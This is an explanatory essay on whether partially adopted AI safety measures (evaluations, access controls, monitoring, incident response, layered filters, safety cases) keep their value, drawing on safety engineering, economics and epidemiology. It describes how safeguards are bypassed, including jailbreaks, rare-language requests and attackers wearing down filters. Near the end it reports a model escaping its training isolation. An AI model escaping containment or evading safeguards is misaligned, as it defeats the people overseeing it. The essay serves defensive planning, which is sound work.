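# Partial adoption of interdependent safety measures under a limited budget

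## The measures and the ways they depend on one another

AI safety measures are steps an organisation takes to make harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system less likely or less severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with more than 100 contributors, describes 37 practices for managing risk and another 17 technical safeguards, and notes that not every method will suit every developer. A small organisation can rarely pay for all of these, so it needs to know whether the measures it adopts still work without the ones it leaves out.

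The effect of adopting only some safety measures depends on how the measures affect one another. The most important kinds here are evaluations, access controls, monitoring and incident response.

### One company testing one model

Suppose a company has trained a model that writes and runs software. Before release, the company wants to know whether the model can break into computer systems. Its staff prepare an evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, run to inform a decision. They set up practice computers with known flaws and count how many the model breaks into.

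The count reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Many developers therefore write down in advance what they will do, in an "if-then commitment". If the model reaches a stated level of ability, the company adds stated protections or holds the model back. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. The three companies responded with stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. But this process can fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a test may miss an ability, staff may misunderstand a result, and managers may override an accurate result because they have other priorities.

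While the test runs, the company also needs access controls, which limit who or what can reach a system and what the system itself can reach. Only the test team can log in to the model, and the model runs in an isolated environment with no route to the internet. This isolation works even when no one is monitoring the model. It also affects what the test result means, because the score describes the model with the tools and permissions it had during the test. If the company later connects the model to live systems, that score may understate the danger.

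Monitoring means watching a system in use or under test for signs of harm. Developers can monitor the requests a model receives, its internal computations, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, its outputs, and the hardware it runs on. In this case, the company logs every network connection the model attempts, and software raises an alert if the model tries to reach anything outside the test environment.

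Incident response consists of the people, authority and procedures that stop, contain and repair a harmful event once someone has noticed it. When an alert arrives, someone has to receive it, understand it and have the authority to stop the run. If it arrives at two in the morning and the engineer on duty needs permission from a director who is asleep, the company records the accident but does not prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki write that detection without usable authority to intervene "may leave a hazard unaddressed". They also note that enforced permissions and automatic containment can block some harmful actions that nobody has identified, so a company without a night shift might do better with an automatic cut-off.

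Afterwards the team can turn what went wrong into a new test, which brings the sequence back to evaluation. Many companies seem to miss this step. Studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in 2025 found that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

Sienicki and Sienicki present the whole sequence as a chain: evaluate, limit autonomy and access, authorise, monitor, intervene. Their paper is conceptual and includes no measurements from any company. It gives good reasons to expect the links to matter but doesn't estimate how much they matter.

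### Three kinds of partial adoption

An organisation can fall short of the full set in three ways, and a checklist will usually reveal only one of them.

It can have fewer measures. The company in the example might run evaluations and isolate its test environment but have no incident response plan. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI companies were similarly uneven in keeping their voluntary commitments, doing best at marking AI-generated content and worst at securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

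A company with a limited budget can adopt weaker versions of the measures. It might give its testers two days when they need two weeks, or let them try the model only through the public product. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 report that "red teams", the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, frequently miss flaws when they have limited access or resources. A short test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no flaws.

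The company can also apply sound measures to only some of its activities. It might monitor everything its customers do with the model but nothing that its own researchers do with it. Most of the safety frameworks that AI developers have published concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority deal with other harms, such as unlawful discrimination at scale. A framework may be thorough in the areas it covers, but it offers no protection outside them.

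Narrow coverage is the easiest of the three to overlook, since the organisation can truthfully tick every box.

### A formula for interaction

To compare different kinds of dependence, it helps to put a number on them. Expected harm is the harm each possible accident would do, multiplied by its probability and added up over all the accidents. Let R be the share of expected harm that a measure removes. If an organisation expects £1 million of harm a year with no measures and £400,000 with measure A, then R(A) is 0.6. The interaction between measures A and B is

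I(A,B) = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B)

The two measures are complements when I is positive, meaning that together they remove more than the sum of what each removes alone, and substitutes when I is negative, meaning that they remove less. R(A and B) − R(B) is what A adds for an organisation that already has B, so a positive I also means that A is worth more once B is in place. Management research uses "complements" in the same sense. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of studies on the design of organisations, uses Milgrom and Roberts's definition, in which doing more of one thing increases the returns from doing more of the other.

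Epidemiologists have used the same arithmetic for decades to study causes of disease. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, apply it to lung cancer data. The risk was 0.11% for non-smokers who were not exposed to asbestos, 0.67% for non-smokers who were, 0.95% for smokers who were not exposed, and 4.50% for smokers who were. Asbestos alone adds 0.56 percentage points and smoking alone adds 0.84. Together they add 4.39, which is 2.99 more than the sum of their separate effects.

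By the same figures, removing the asbestos alone cuts the risk for a smoker exposed to it by 79%. Giving up smoking alone cuts the risk by 85%, and doing both cuts it by 98%, so I is about −0.66. These results assume that ending an exposure returns a person to the risk of someone who never had it, which is generous for smoking. Because the two hazards strengthen each other, removing either one takes away most of the danger, which makes the two protections substitutes.

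The formula adds and subtracts, but a researcher could multiply and divide instead, and the choice can reverse the answer. Smoking and asbestos together raise the risk about 41-fold, while multiplying their separate effects gives about 53-fold, so the interaction becomes negative on a ratio scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend always checking the additive scale, because it shows where a limited resource does the most good. They imagine 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. The drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 4% to 9% in the second. The ratio is better in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but the doses would cure three extra people there and five in the second. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* also supports using the additive scale in work on disease prevention. An organisation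 with a fixed safety budget faces a similar choice about where to spend it.

VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of two scales, additive or multiplicative. Calling two safety measures "interdependent" without giving the scale and sign of their interaction therefore tells the reader little more than that both have an effect.

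### Four invented cases

The numbers in the following cases are made up. Nobody has good values of R for AI safety measures, and the gaps in the evidence that Bengio and colleagues list include how much measures reduce risk in real-world conditions. The sign of I is often easier to work out than its size, because the sign follows from how the harm would come about.

| Case | R(A) | R(B) | R(A and B) | I(A,B) |
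|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers on one route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Detection and response | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Two separate accidental hazards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two doors and a burglar | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |

Defence in depth places several protections on the same route to harm, so that one can fail without harm following. For example, one filter might check the requests that users send to a model and a second might check the model's answers, with each stopping half of the harmful requests that reach it. Of 100 harmful requests, the first filter stops 50, the second stops 25 of the remaining 50, and 25 get through. Together the filters remove 0.75 of the harm, which is less than 0.5 plus 0.5 because the second filter has less left to catch. Stopping half is a fair figure for a single layer, since attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about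 half the time in tests of models released up to July 2025.

An organisation that can afford only one of these filters gets 0.5 of a possible 0.75, or two thirds of the protection. Three such layers give 0.875, and losing one leaves 0.75. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but two filters built on the same model may well miss the same requests.

Detection and response, by contrast, are complements. An alarm that nobody answers stops no one, and a guard who never hears of the break-in stays where he is. Together they remove only 0.6 of the harm, because the alarm misses some events and the guard reaches others late. *Intrusion Detection Misconception* (Betts, 1990) argues that intrusion detectors do not provide protection, but can be a major component of a system that also assesses alarms and delays the intruder. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a United States military handbook,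 is stricter and does not allow a designer to leave out or compromise any element of the system. Every element matters because an intruder with enough time will get through any barrier. After the alarm sounds, the barrier must hold for longer than the guards need to assess the alarm and arrive. A weak measure can therefore be worth as little as a missing one. For example, a wall that holds for ten minutes is enough if the guards need seven, but if they need twelve, the system fails even though the organisation has paid for an alarm, a wall and a guard force.

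The zeros in this case are a simplification. A visible alarm may deter some intruders, and an engineer may notice a runaway test without an alert. Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers would shrink I without changing its sign.

Suppose an organisation faces two unrelated hazards. Half of its expected harm comes from staff who paste customer records into a public chatbot, and half from a coding assistant that might delete a database by mistake. A filter on outgoing text removes the first hazard, and a read-only permission removes the second. Each measure is worth 0.5 with or without the other, so I is zero. The organisation can buy them in either order, and buying only one still removes half of the expected harm.

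The house with two doors also has two routes and one measure for each, but the burglar tries both doors and uses whichever is open. Locking only one door therefore gains nothing, while locking both keeps the burglar out. This is a weakest-link structure, in which the weakest measure determines how well the whole is protected. AI systems have had a similar weakness. Researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were rare in their training data, so a user whose request failed in English could try it in Swahili. Many of the newest models resist this trick, though people keep finding others. Real burglars vary in persistence, and locking only the front door does stop those who never try the back. The weakest-link structure describes real cases more closely when the adversary is more determined.

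Measures can be interdependent in opposite ways. When they are layers on one route, each adds less value if the others are present, and an incomplete set keeps most of its worth. When they are steps in one process, or locks on alternative doors, an incomplete set may be worth nothing. In *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes*, Siggelkow (2002) found a similar contrast in a mathematical model of firms. Systems of complements become more fragile as the interaction grows stronger, whereas systems of substitutes can become more stable. Misjudging complements also cost the firms more than misjudging substitutes. The model concerns business decisions, not accidents, but it suggests that safety managers should worry more about misjudging complements.

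Most organisations have both kinds. In the earlier example of the company and its test, suppose that the isolated environment stops 0.5 of the harm, and that monitoring and incident response together stop 0.6 of whatever gets past it. All three measures together stop 0.8 of the harm. Without the isolation, the company still stops 0.6. Without incident response, it stops only the 0.5 that the isolation provides, and the money spent on monitoring is wasted. A manager who cuts one of the three measures could therefore lose a quarter of the protection or more than a third, depending on which one goes.

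### The question and four answers

When an organisation cannot afford every recommended measure, do the ones it adopts keep their value without the rest? The evidence comes largely from hospitals and from field trials of social programmes, with the incidents at AI companies in 2026 as a more direct but much smaller source. There are four main positions:

- Each measure reduces risk by itself, so an organisation gains something from every measure it can afford.
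- The measures work only as a complete set, and a gap anywhere takes away most of the protection.
- A partial set can be worse than none, for instance because people who feel protected take risks they would otherwise have avoided.
- An organisation should adopt a small core of measures whole, and extend it as money allows.

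## First position: each measure reduces risk by itself

A small company can give its AI coding assistant read-only access to the customer database in an afternoon. The restriction protects the records whether or not the company ever evaluates the assistant, monitors it or writes an incident response plan. If the company waited until it could afford every measure, the assistant would keep full permissions for months.

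On this view, an organisation should buy protection piece by piece, starting with whatever removes the most risk for its price and adding more as money allows. A low price isn't enough, because a £500 training video that changes nobody's behaviour removes no risk.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed over about ten years. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traces it to the 1980s, a period of intense debate about human error and accidents.

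*Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains the model to doctors. High-technology systems have many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people or procedures. Each layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer does not normally cause an accident, because another layer covers it. Harm occurs only when the holes in many layers briefly line up.

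Reason gives two causes for the holes. "Active failures" are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. "Latent conditions" come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. At an AI company, an engineer who switches off a filter to finish a demonstration commits an active failure, while a manager who sends every alert to one overworked employee creates a latent condition.

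The model explains why an extra layer helps, but it doesn't show that an organisation can safely stop after one or two. Reason puts no numbers on the slices, and he favours a comprehensive programme aimed at the person, the team, the task, the workplace and the institution. The claim that stopping early sacrifices little safety comes from arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of independent layers

In the earlier example of two filters that each stop half of what reaches them, the first removes 50 points of harm in 100 and the second removes 25. A third filter would remove 12.5 and a fourth 6.25. An organisation that planned four filters but ran out of money after two would remove 75 of the 93.75 points that all four would have removed, which is 80% of the protection with half the filters.

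If each layer fails with probability p and the failures are independent, n layers let through a share pⁿ of the harm. When the layers differ in strength, that share is the product of their failure probabilities, so the order of purchase doesn't affect the final result. It does affect how well protected the organisation is while it saves up for the remaining layers.

Suppose an organisation can buy three layers. One costs £2,000 and stops 20% of what reaches it, another costs £10,000 and stops 50%, and the last costs £40,000 and stops 60%. The two cheaper layers together remove 60% of the risk for £12,000. The expensive layer alone removes the same amount but costs more than three times as much. If the organisation adds it after buying the other two, it removes only another 24% of the original risk, because it stops 60% of the remaining 40%.

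Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, builds a mathematical theory of cybersecurity on the same multiplication. He notes that a defence which is both effective and inexpensive needs no detailed economic analysis before an organisation buys it. But his theory also contains a difficulty for anyone who wants to stop early. When N independent attackers try to get in, the chance that at least one succeeds is

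L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With layers that each stop half of the attackers, the formula gives these results:

| Layers | Chance that a single attacker gets in | Chance that at least one of ten gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 25% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 27.2% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 14.6% |

Which column matters depends on how the harm adds up. If each successful attack does a small amount of damage, as when fraudsters use a chatbot to write scam messages, halving the successes halves the harm, and the first layer is the most valuable. If one success does all the damage, as when someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, the last column applies. In that column, the first layer reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and the fourth reduces it by 26 points. Two layers together remove 5.6% of the risk, while either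 one alone removes 0.1%. The layers are therefore complements even though they fail independently, and an organisation that stops after one has wasted most of its money.

Lohn finds that the number of layers defenders need grows much more slowly than the number of attackers. If each layer stops half of the attackers, twice as many attackers call for roughly one more layer. Lohn adds that attackers tend to resemble one another because hackers form close communities, so a defence that defeats one will often defeat the next, which brings the result nearer to the single-attacker column. Even so, the claim that stopping early loses little holds best for accidents and for harms that come in many small pieces.

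### Layered safeguards for AI

Bengio and colleagues apply the Swiss cheese model to AI in their 2026 report. They compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which prevents every infection but which together can reduce the risk substantially. The comparison fits the first position because a person who has only soap still lowers their risk by washing their hands.

For an AI system, the layers might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering users' inputs, filtering the model's outputs, and monitoring the content. Some layers are outside the developer's control. For instance, restrictions on the materials for a biological weapon could still stop an attacker who got past every safeguard on the model.

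Bengio and colleagues also consider safeguards one at a time, and several appear useful by themselves. They call content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though filters need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. They also describe "sandboxing", which prevents an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world, as an effective way to limit the harm it can do, though a sandboxed agent can no longer carry out some of its tasks.

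There is little evidence from real use for these judgements, and Bengio and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. That lack also makes it hard to tell how consistently companies follow the practices. Bengio and colleagues want more research on how well safeguards work for different users, including small and medium-sized enterprises, which are among the organisations most likely to have only some of the safeguards. They also expect defence in depth to be less effective against systemic risks, which arise when AI spreads through a whole economy.

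The report therefore gives good reasons to think that several layers protect better than one. But it has no figures for how much protection a company gets from two layers out of five, which a manager with a limited budget would want to know.

### Several modest layers or one good one

Someone who accepts the case for layers still has to decide how many to divide the budget among. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives reasons for funding many layers and reasons for funding only a few.

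Diminishing returns favour spreading a limited budget across several measures. A country's thousandth nuclear warhead does far less to deter an invader than its tenth, so the money would do more good on another kind of defence. Spreading the budget also hedges against mistakes, because even software that experts have checked thoroughly may contain an undiscovered flaw. Some threats also need separate defences. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may catch someone building a dangerous virus, but it will miss a virus that jumps from animals to people.

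At a small scale, however, returns may increase. OscarD suggests that an organisation's only researcher may achieve more by working on a single layer than by dividing their time among several. Extra layers also make a system harder to think about as a whole and give attackers more connections to exploit. A sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little additional effort.

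Another reader objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good first one can fail, rather than choosing between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD replied that limited resources force the choice. The reply seems right for an organisation that cannot afford two good barriers, though the engineers' practice is a useful warning against relying on a single barrier for longer than necessary.

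The post contains no data, but Lohn helps show how the size of the budget could settle the question. He assumes that more reliable layers cost more. In a simplified version with invented prices, a layer costs £10,000 divided by its failure rate. A budget of £100,000 then buys one layer that fails 10% of the time, four that fail 40% of the time, or seven that fail 70% of the time. If the layers are independent, the one layer lets through 10% of the harm, the four let through 2.6%, and the seven let through 8.2%.

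With £30,000, the company should instead buy one layer, which fails a third of the time. If it buys two layers at £15,000 each, each layer fails two thirds of the time, and both fail together 44% of the time. One layer and two work equally well at £40,000, and below that the company should concentrate its money. These thresholds depend entirely on the assumed prices, and real measures do not come in every strength. Still, the example shows how OscarD's arguments for spreading and for concentrating could both be correct, for organisations of different sizes.

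Concentrating the budget on one measure is compatible with the first position, which requires only that this measure be worth having by itself. A company with £30,000 that took this approach would start with a single measure and implement it properly.

### Buying safety at the best rate

A safety measure costs money, and it may also slow down the staff or make the AI system less useful. A company that can afford the measure may still reject it because of the delay. Buck Shlegeris considers all these burdens in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published in June 2026 by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI.

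In his model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Within that limit, it adopts the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. Suppose a developer will accept a 10% slowdown and faces three separate hazards. A filter on users' requests removes 30 points of risk and slows the work by 2%. A second signature on risky code changes removes 20 points for a 4% slowdown, and isolating every experiment removes 40 points for 10%. The developer adopts the filter and the second signature, which together remove 50 points for a 6% slowdown, and does not isolate the experiments.

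People who want more safety can then either improve the technology or persuade the developer to accept a 16% slowdown. For example, if they found a way to isolate experiments with only a 4% slowdown, all three measures would fit within the allowance.

Shlegeris thinks the model fits a "rushed reasonable developer", a company that shares the safety advocate's beliefs but fears that a competitor will overtake it. The model can also fit a company that doesn't share those beliefs, if it makes concessions within a fixed budget and lets well-informed people choose them. Employees who threaten to resign might strike such a bargain, and they would ask for the changes that bring the most safety within that budget.

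The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm its staff will adopt whatever calms them at the lowest cost. Outside assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, and lawmakers have to choose verifiable measures in advance. In each case the company buys what satisfies the people pressing it, so its spending is much less closely tied to actual risk. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the simple bargain.

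Small organisations are open to the same pressure. If a large customer asks in a questionnaire for a written AI policy and doesn't mention database permissions, the company may well write the policy first. It then has good commercial reasons to ignore the advice to buy the most risk reduction for the money, even though the advice is sound. An outsider who sees that a company has adopted five of twenty measures therefore cannot assume they are the best five.

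### What the position needs to be true

All the multiplication above assumes that the layers fail independently, but in hospitals they fail together more often than that assumption predicts. AHRQ, the United States government's agency for health-care research and quality, describes a hurried technologist who mislabels an X-ray and a surgeon, also hurried, who doesn't notice. If two layers that each stop half of the harm always fail on the same occasions, the pair stops 50 points of harm instead of 75. A company that leaves out the second layer then loses no protection, but a company that pays for both and assumes they are independent is less safe than it believes.

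The measures also have to work without one another. Read-only access to a database works alone, as does a filter that blocks requests by itself, but an alert doesn't work unless someone has the authority to act on it. A manager who scores each measure separately, by the risk it removes per pound, will therefore rate detection and response at or near zero, and the company will buy neither, even if the pair would have been the best value on the list.

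## Second position: the measures work only as a complete set

An alarm and a guard stop intruders only if an organisation has both. On the second position, most safety measures are like this, and a company that pays for eight out of ten may get little or nothing in return. On this view, its managers should either pay for the other two or do without the AI system.

The theory comes mainly from economists, who had factories and public works in mind rather than accidents.

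### Why changing one practice at a time can fail

*The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) models the move from mass production to flexible factories, which make many products and respond quickly to the market. A hypothetical factory shows why that move is hard to make in stages.

Suppose the factory makes one design of chair, at a profit of £100,000 a month. If the manager buys a machine that can switch between designs in minutes but keeps making the same chair, the cost of the machine reduces profit to £90,000. If the manager keeps the old machine and offers twelve designs, every switch stops the line for a day and profit falls to £85,000. With both the new machine and the twelve designs, profit rises to £120,000.

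The two changes are complements, because the machine loses £10,000 a month in a factory with one design and gains £35,000 in a factory with twelve. A cautious manager who tries each change separately and keeps only the changes that make money will reject both.

Economists often assume that profit varies smoothly and has a single peak, so that small improvements eventually reach it. Milgrom and Roberts used a method that doesn't need this assumption. When measures strongly complement each other, profit may have two peaks with lower profit between them, and a manager who makes only small changes that each raise profit cannot get from one peak to the other.

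A company could make the same mistake by trying out monitoring with nobody to answer the alerts, and then concluding that monitoring doesn't work.

Measures can be complements and still be useful alone. If A and B each remove 30% of the harm alone and 80% together, they are complements, but an organisation that can afford only one still removes 30%. The second position requires a much stronger dependence, in which an incomplete set removes little or none of the harm.

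### Steps in a chain

Michael Kremer described one in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). An O-ring is a rubber seal, and the failure of one destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer was trying to explain differences in wages and productivity between countries, and he modelled production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. In its simplest form, the chance that the whole process succeeds is

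P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the chance that one step succeeds, and the steps fail independently.

A company's response to a runaway AI agent might have five steps. Software records what the agent does, recognises it as dangerous and alerts the engineer on duty, who then has to understand the alert and stop the agent. If each step works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. Perfecting one step raises the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, to 66%. If the other four steps each work only half the time, perfecting the same step raises the success rate by 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.3%.

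The gain from improving one step is proportional to the product of the other steps' success rates, so it is zero if any of the others never works. The gain is also small when every step is weak. A company that funds all five steps so thinly that each works only half the time stops about 3% of incidents.

The Swiss cheese model also multiplies probabilities, but they are the probabilities that each layer fails. Five independent filters that each stop 90% of harmful requests let through one request in 100,000, while a chain that needs all five of its steps to work, each also 90% reliable, fails 41% of the time.

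When every step in a process must succeed, money is usually best spent on the weakest one. If four steps each have a 0.9 chance of success and a fifth has a 0.5 chance, the process succeeds 33% of the time. Raising the weakest step to 0.6 adds 6.6 percentage points, whereas raising one of the others to 1 adds 3.6.

The company may also be able to shorten the chain to three steps by replacing the alert and the engineer with an automatic cut-off. If the cut-off works 90% of the time, the success rate rises from 59% to 73%.

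### The lowest dike

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island divided among its owners like a pie. Each owner builds a dike along their stretch of coast. Water that gets over any dike floods the whole island, so the lowest dike determines how well everyone is protected.

If four owners build their dikes to three metres and the fifth builds to one, all five have one metre of protection. Raising a three-metre dike to four metres adds nothing. This dependence is stricter than in Kremer's chain, where improving a strong step still helps a little as long as the other steps sometimes work.

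Hirshleifer asked how much people would contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Usually each person is tempted to let the others pay. On the island that temptation is weaker, because an owner who skimps on their section of the dike floods their own land too. But no owner has a reason to build higher than the lowest section built by their neighbours.

Departments in a company can be in the same position. Suppose research, sales and customer support each connect an AI agent to the internal network, and an attacker who takes over any one of the agents can reach everything. If sales refuses to restrict its agent, the other two departments gain little from restricting theirs and may reasonably stop. The company would do better with a modest restriction on all three agents than a strict one on two. Australia's government similarly advises organisations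 to bring all of the Essential Eight, its list of cyber-security measures, to the same level before raising any of them further.

The island comparison fits attackers better than accidents, because restricting the research agent prevents that agent's own mistakes whatever the sales department does.

### A test in the steel industry

The classic evidence that practices can depend on one another this strongly comes from steelworks. In *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) compared 36 similar finishing lines belonging to 17 companies, using data they collected themselves. An earlier working paper by Ichniowski and colleagues describes visits to 26 plants that all used one specific process, so differences in productivity were less likely to come from differences in what the plants made.

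Some lines had a full set of newer practices, including teams, incentive pay, flexible job assignments, training and employment security. Others had narrow jobs, strict work rules and hourly pay with close supervision. The lines with the full set were substantially more productive. In the working paper, Ichniowski and colleagues also report that adopting practices in isolation had no effect on productivity.

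Incentive pay might achieve little without employment security, because a worker who thinks of a faster method may keep quiet if it could put a colleague out of work.

However, the plants chose their own practices, so the lines with the full set may have differed from the rest in other ways. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) found that the youngest plants were considerably more likely to have the new practices. Young plants may also have newer machines or better managers, either of which could raise productivity.

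Ichniowski and Shaw had a partial answer. They argued that the lines were so similar that each could expect about the same gain from the new practices. The plants that held back must therefore mostly have faced greater obstacles, such as having to learn about the practices and overcome resistance from managers and workers with long histories under the old ones. If so, the companies didn't simply adopt the practices wherever they would work best, which removes one source of bias.

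It leaves another problem that matters more for the second position. A plant whose staff resist change might introduce a single practice half-heartedly and gain nothing because of the resistance, rather than because the other practices were missing. In a later paper on this kind of research, Ichniowski and Shaw say that understanding who adopts which practices is central to the method.

Partial adoption was also common. Ichniowski and Shaw (1999), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance*, studied 41 steel lines in Japan and the United States. The Japanese lines shared a common system of practices, while most of the American plants had one or two of its features. Those American plants may have been paying for practices that had no effect, or they may have gained a little, since a study of 41 lines could easily miss a small effect.

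The steel studies make it credible that a partial set of measures can have an effect too small to detect. But they concern pay and job design, and a read-only permission doesn't need a team's cooperation the way incentive pay does. The result seems more relevant to measures that depend on staff, such as reporting incidents or answering alerts.

### Counting only complete care

In *All-or-None Measurement Raises the Bar on Performance* (2006), Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick argued for scoring incomplete medical care as a failure. Under their rule, a patient counts as treated only if staff delivered every element of care the patient should have received.

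Suppose the care has five elements and a hospital delivers each of them to 90 patients out of 100. The hospital scores 90% on each element, but its all-or-none score could be anywhere from 50%, if fifty different patients each missed one element, to 90%, if the same ten patients missed all five. If the omissions are independent, the score is 59%, by the same multiplication as in Kremer's chain.

Nolan and Berwick thought the stricter score came closer to what patients want and encouraged staff to treat care as a system. It also leaves more room to show improvement, since a hospital that scores 90% on every element may think it has nearly finished.

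An AI company could score its test runs this way, counting a run as protected only if the isolation was in place, the logs were working, and someone with the authority to stop the run was on duty. A company that met each condition on 18 of 20 runs might have fully protected as few as 14, and this would not be apparent from the separate scores.

The all-or-none score measures only whether staff delivered every element. A patient who received four of the five elements scores zero, even if those four saved the patient's life. Finding out whether partial care helps requires data on patient outcomes.

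### Safety cases for AI

The "safety case" has brought something similar to all-or-none scoring into AI safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays people who report "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past the safeguards, and updates its models every day to block them.

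The developer wants to show that the assistant does not raise the risk above a chosen limit. That conclusion rests on five main claims, each of which depends on different work:

| Claim | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm | Evaluations of its dangerous abilities |
| The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit | Incident response |
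| The tests do not underestimate the risk over the coming month | Skilled, well-paid testers who keep attacking the safeguards after release |
| The estimated risk is below the limit | Safeguards that are strong enough |
| The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective | Lasting commitment from management |

If any claim is false, the argument fails. For example, it fails if the developer takes six months to respond to a new jailbreak, even if the filters are excellent. Even a developer who is 90% sure of each claim can be only 59% sure that all five are true, if the doubts are independent.

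OpenAI wants to bring this kind of argument into training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

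The documents would cover alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. They would apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer could veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines. The company would have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem threatened to invalidate the argument.

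### What happens when one claim fails

These documents don't show that a company with a gap in its measures has no protection. If five claims together prove that an assistant is safe enough, losing one removes the proof, but the assistant may still be safe enough for some other reason. Even if it isn't, the remaining safeguards may be preventing a great deal of harm.

The risk estimate in the example safety case shows the difference. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards work by costing attackers time. Let r be the number of dangerous requests an attacker needs answered, Q the number they would make each day, and E(r) the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success with the safeguards, p_post, is then related to the chance without them, p_pre, by

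p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but only by working for longer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. The full set of safeguards adds 30 days, ten of them from account bans. Out of 100 people who start, 40 would persist for 20 days, 15 for 40 days, and ten for 50 days. The full set therefore cuts the number who get all 100 answers from 40 to ten, a reduction of 75%. Without the bans, 15 people get all the answers, a reduction of 62.5%.

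If the developer's limit is 12 people, removing the bans makes the safety case fail, even though the remaining safeguards still provide five sixths of the original protection.

Some of the safeguards do depend on each other. A ban achieves little unless identity checks make it hard to open another account, so the two are complements. The developer has to learn of a jailbreak before blocking it, but can do so through output filters, reports on the internet or paid submissions. Those three sources are closer to substitutes, and the developer could lose one and still be able to repair the system.

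Clymer and colleagues also simulated a much worse failure, in which one jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to do the harm. A developer who could respond within a month therefore had time to restrict access, provided that someone noticed the jailbreak. The ability to respond was still useful even after the other safeguards had failed. Clymer and colleagues warn that the model is simple and its numbers highly uncertain, and that a month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

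They also note that other combinations of safeguards could support a safety case, so the full set is necessary only for the particular argument they make.

OpenAI's descriptions of its measures are mixed in the same way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company presented monitoring, alignment and security as three "reinforcing" safeguards, which sounds as if each makes the others more effective. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as defence in depth, which reduces dependence on any single safeguard. The company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, and relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected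 actions during training* reports that, by OpenAI's account, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes when a model escaped its isolation in September 2026.

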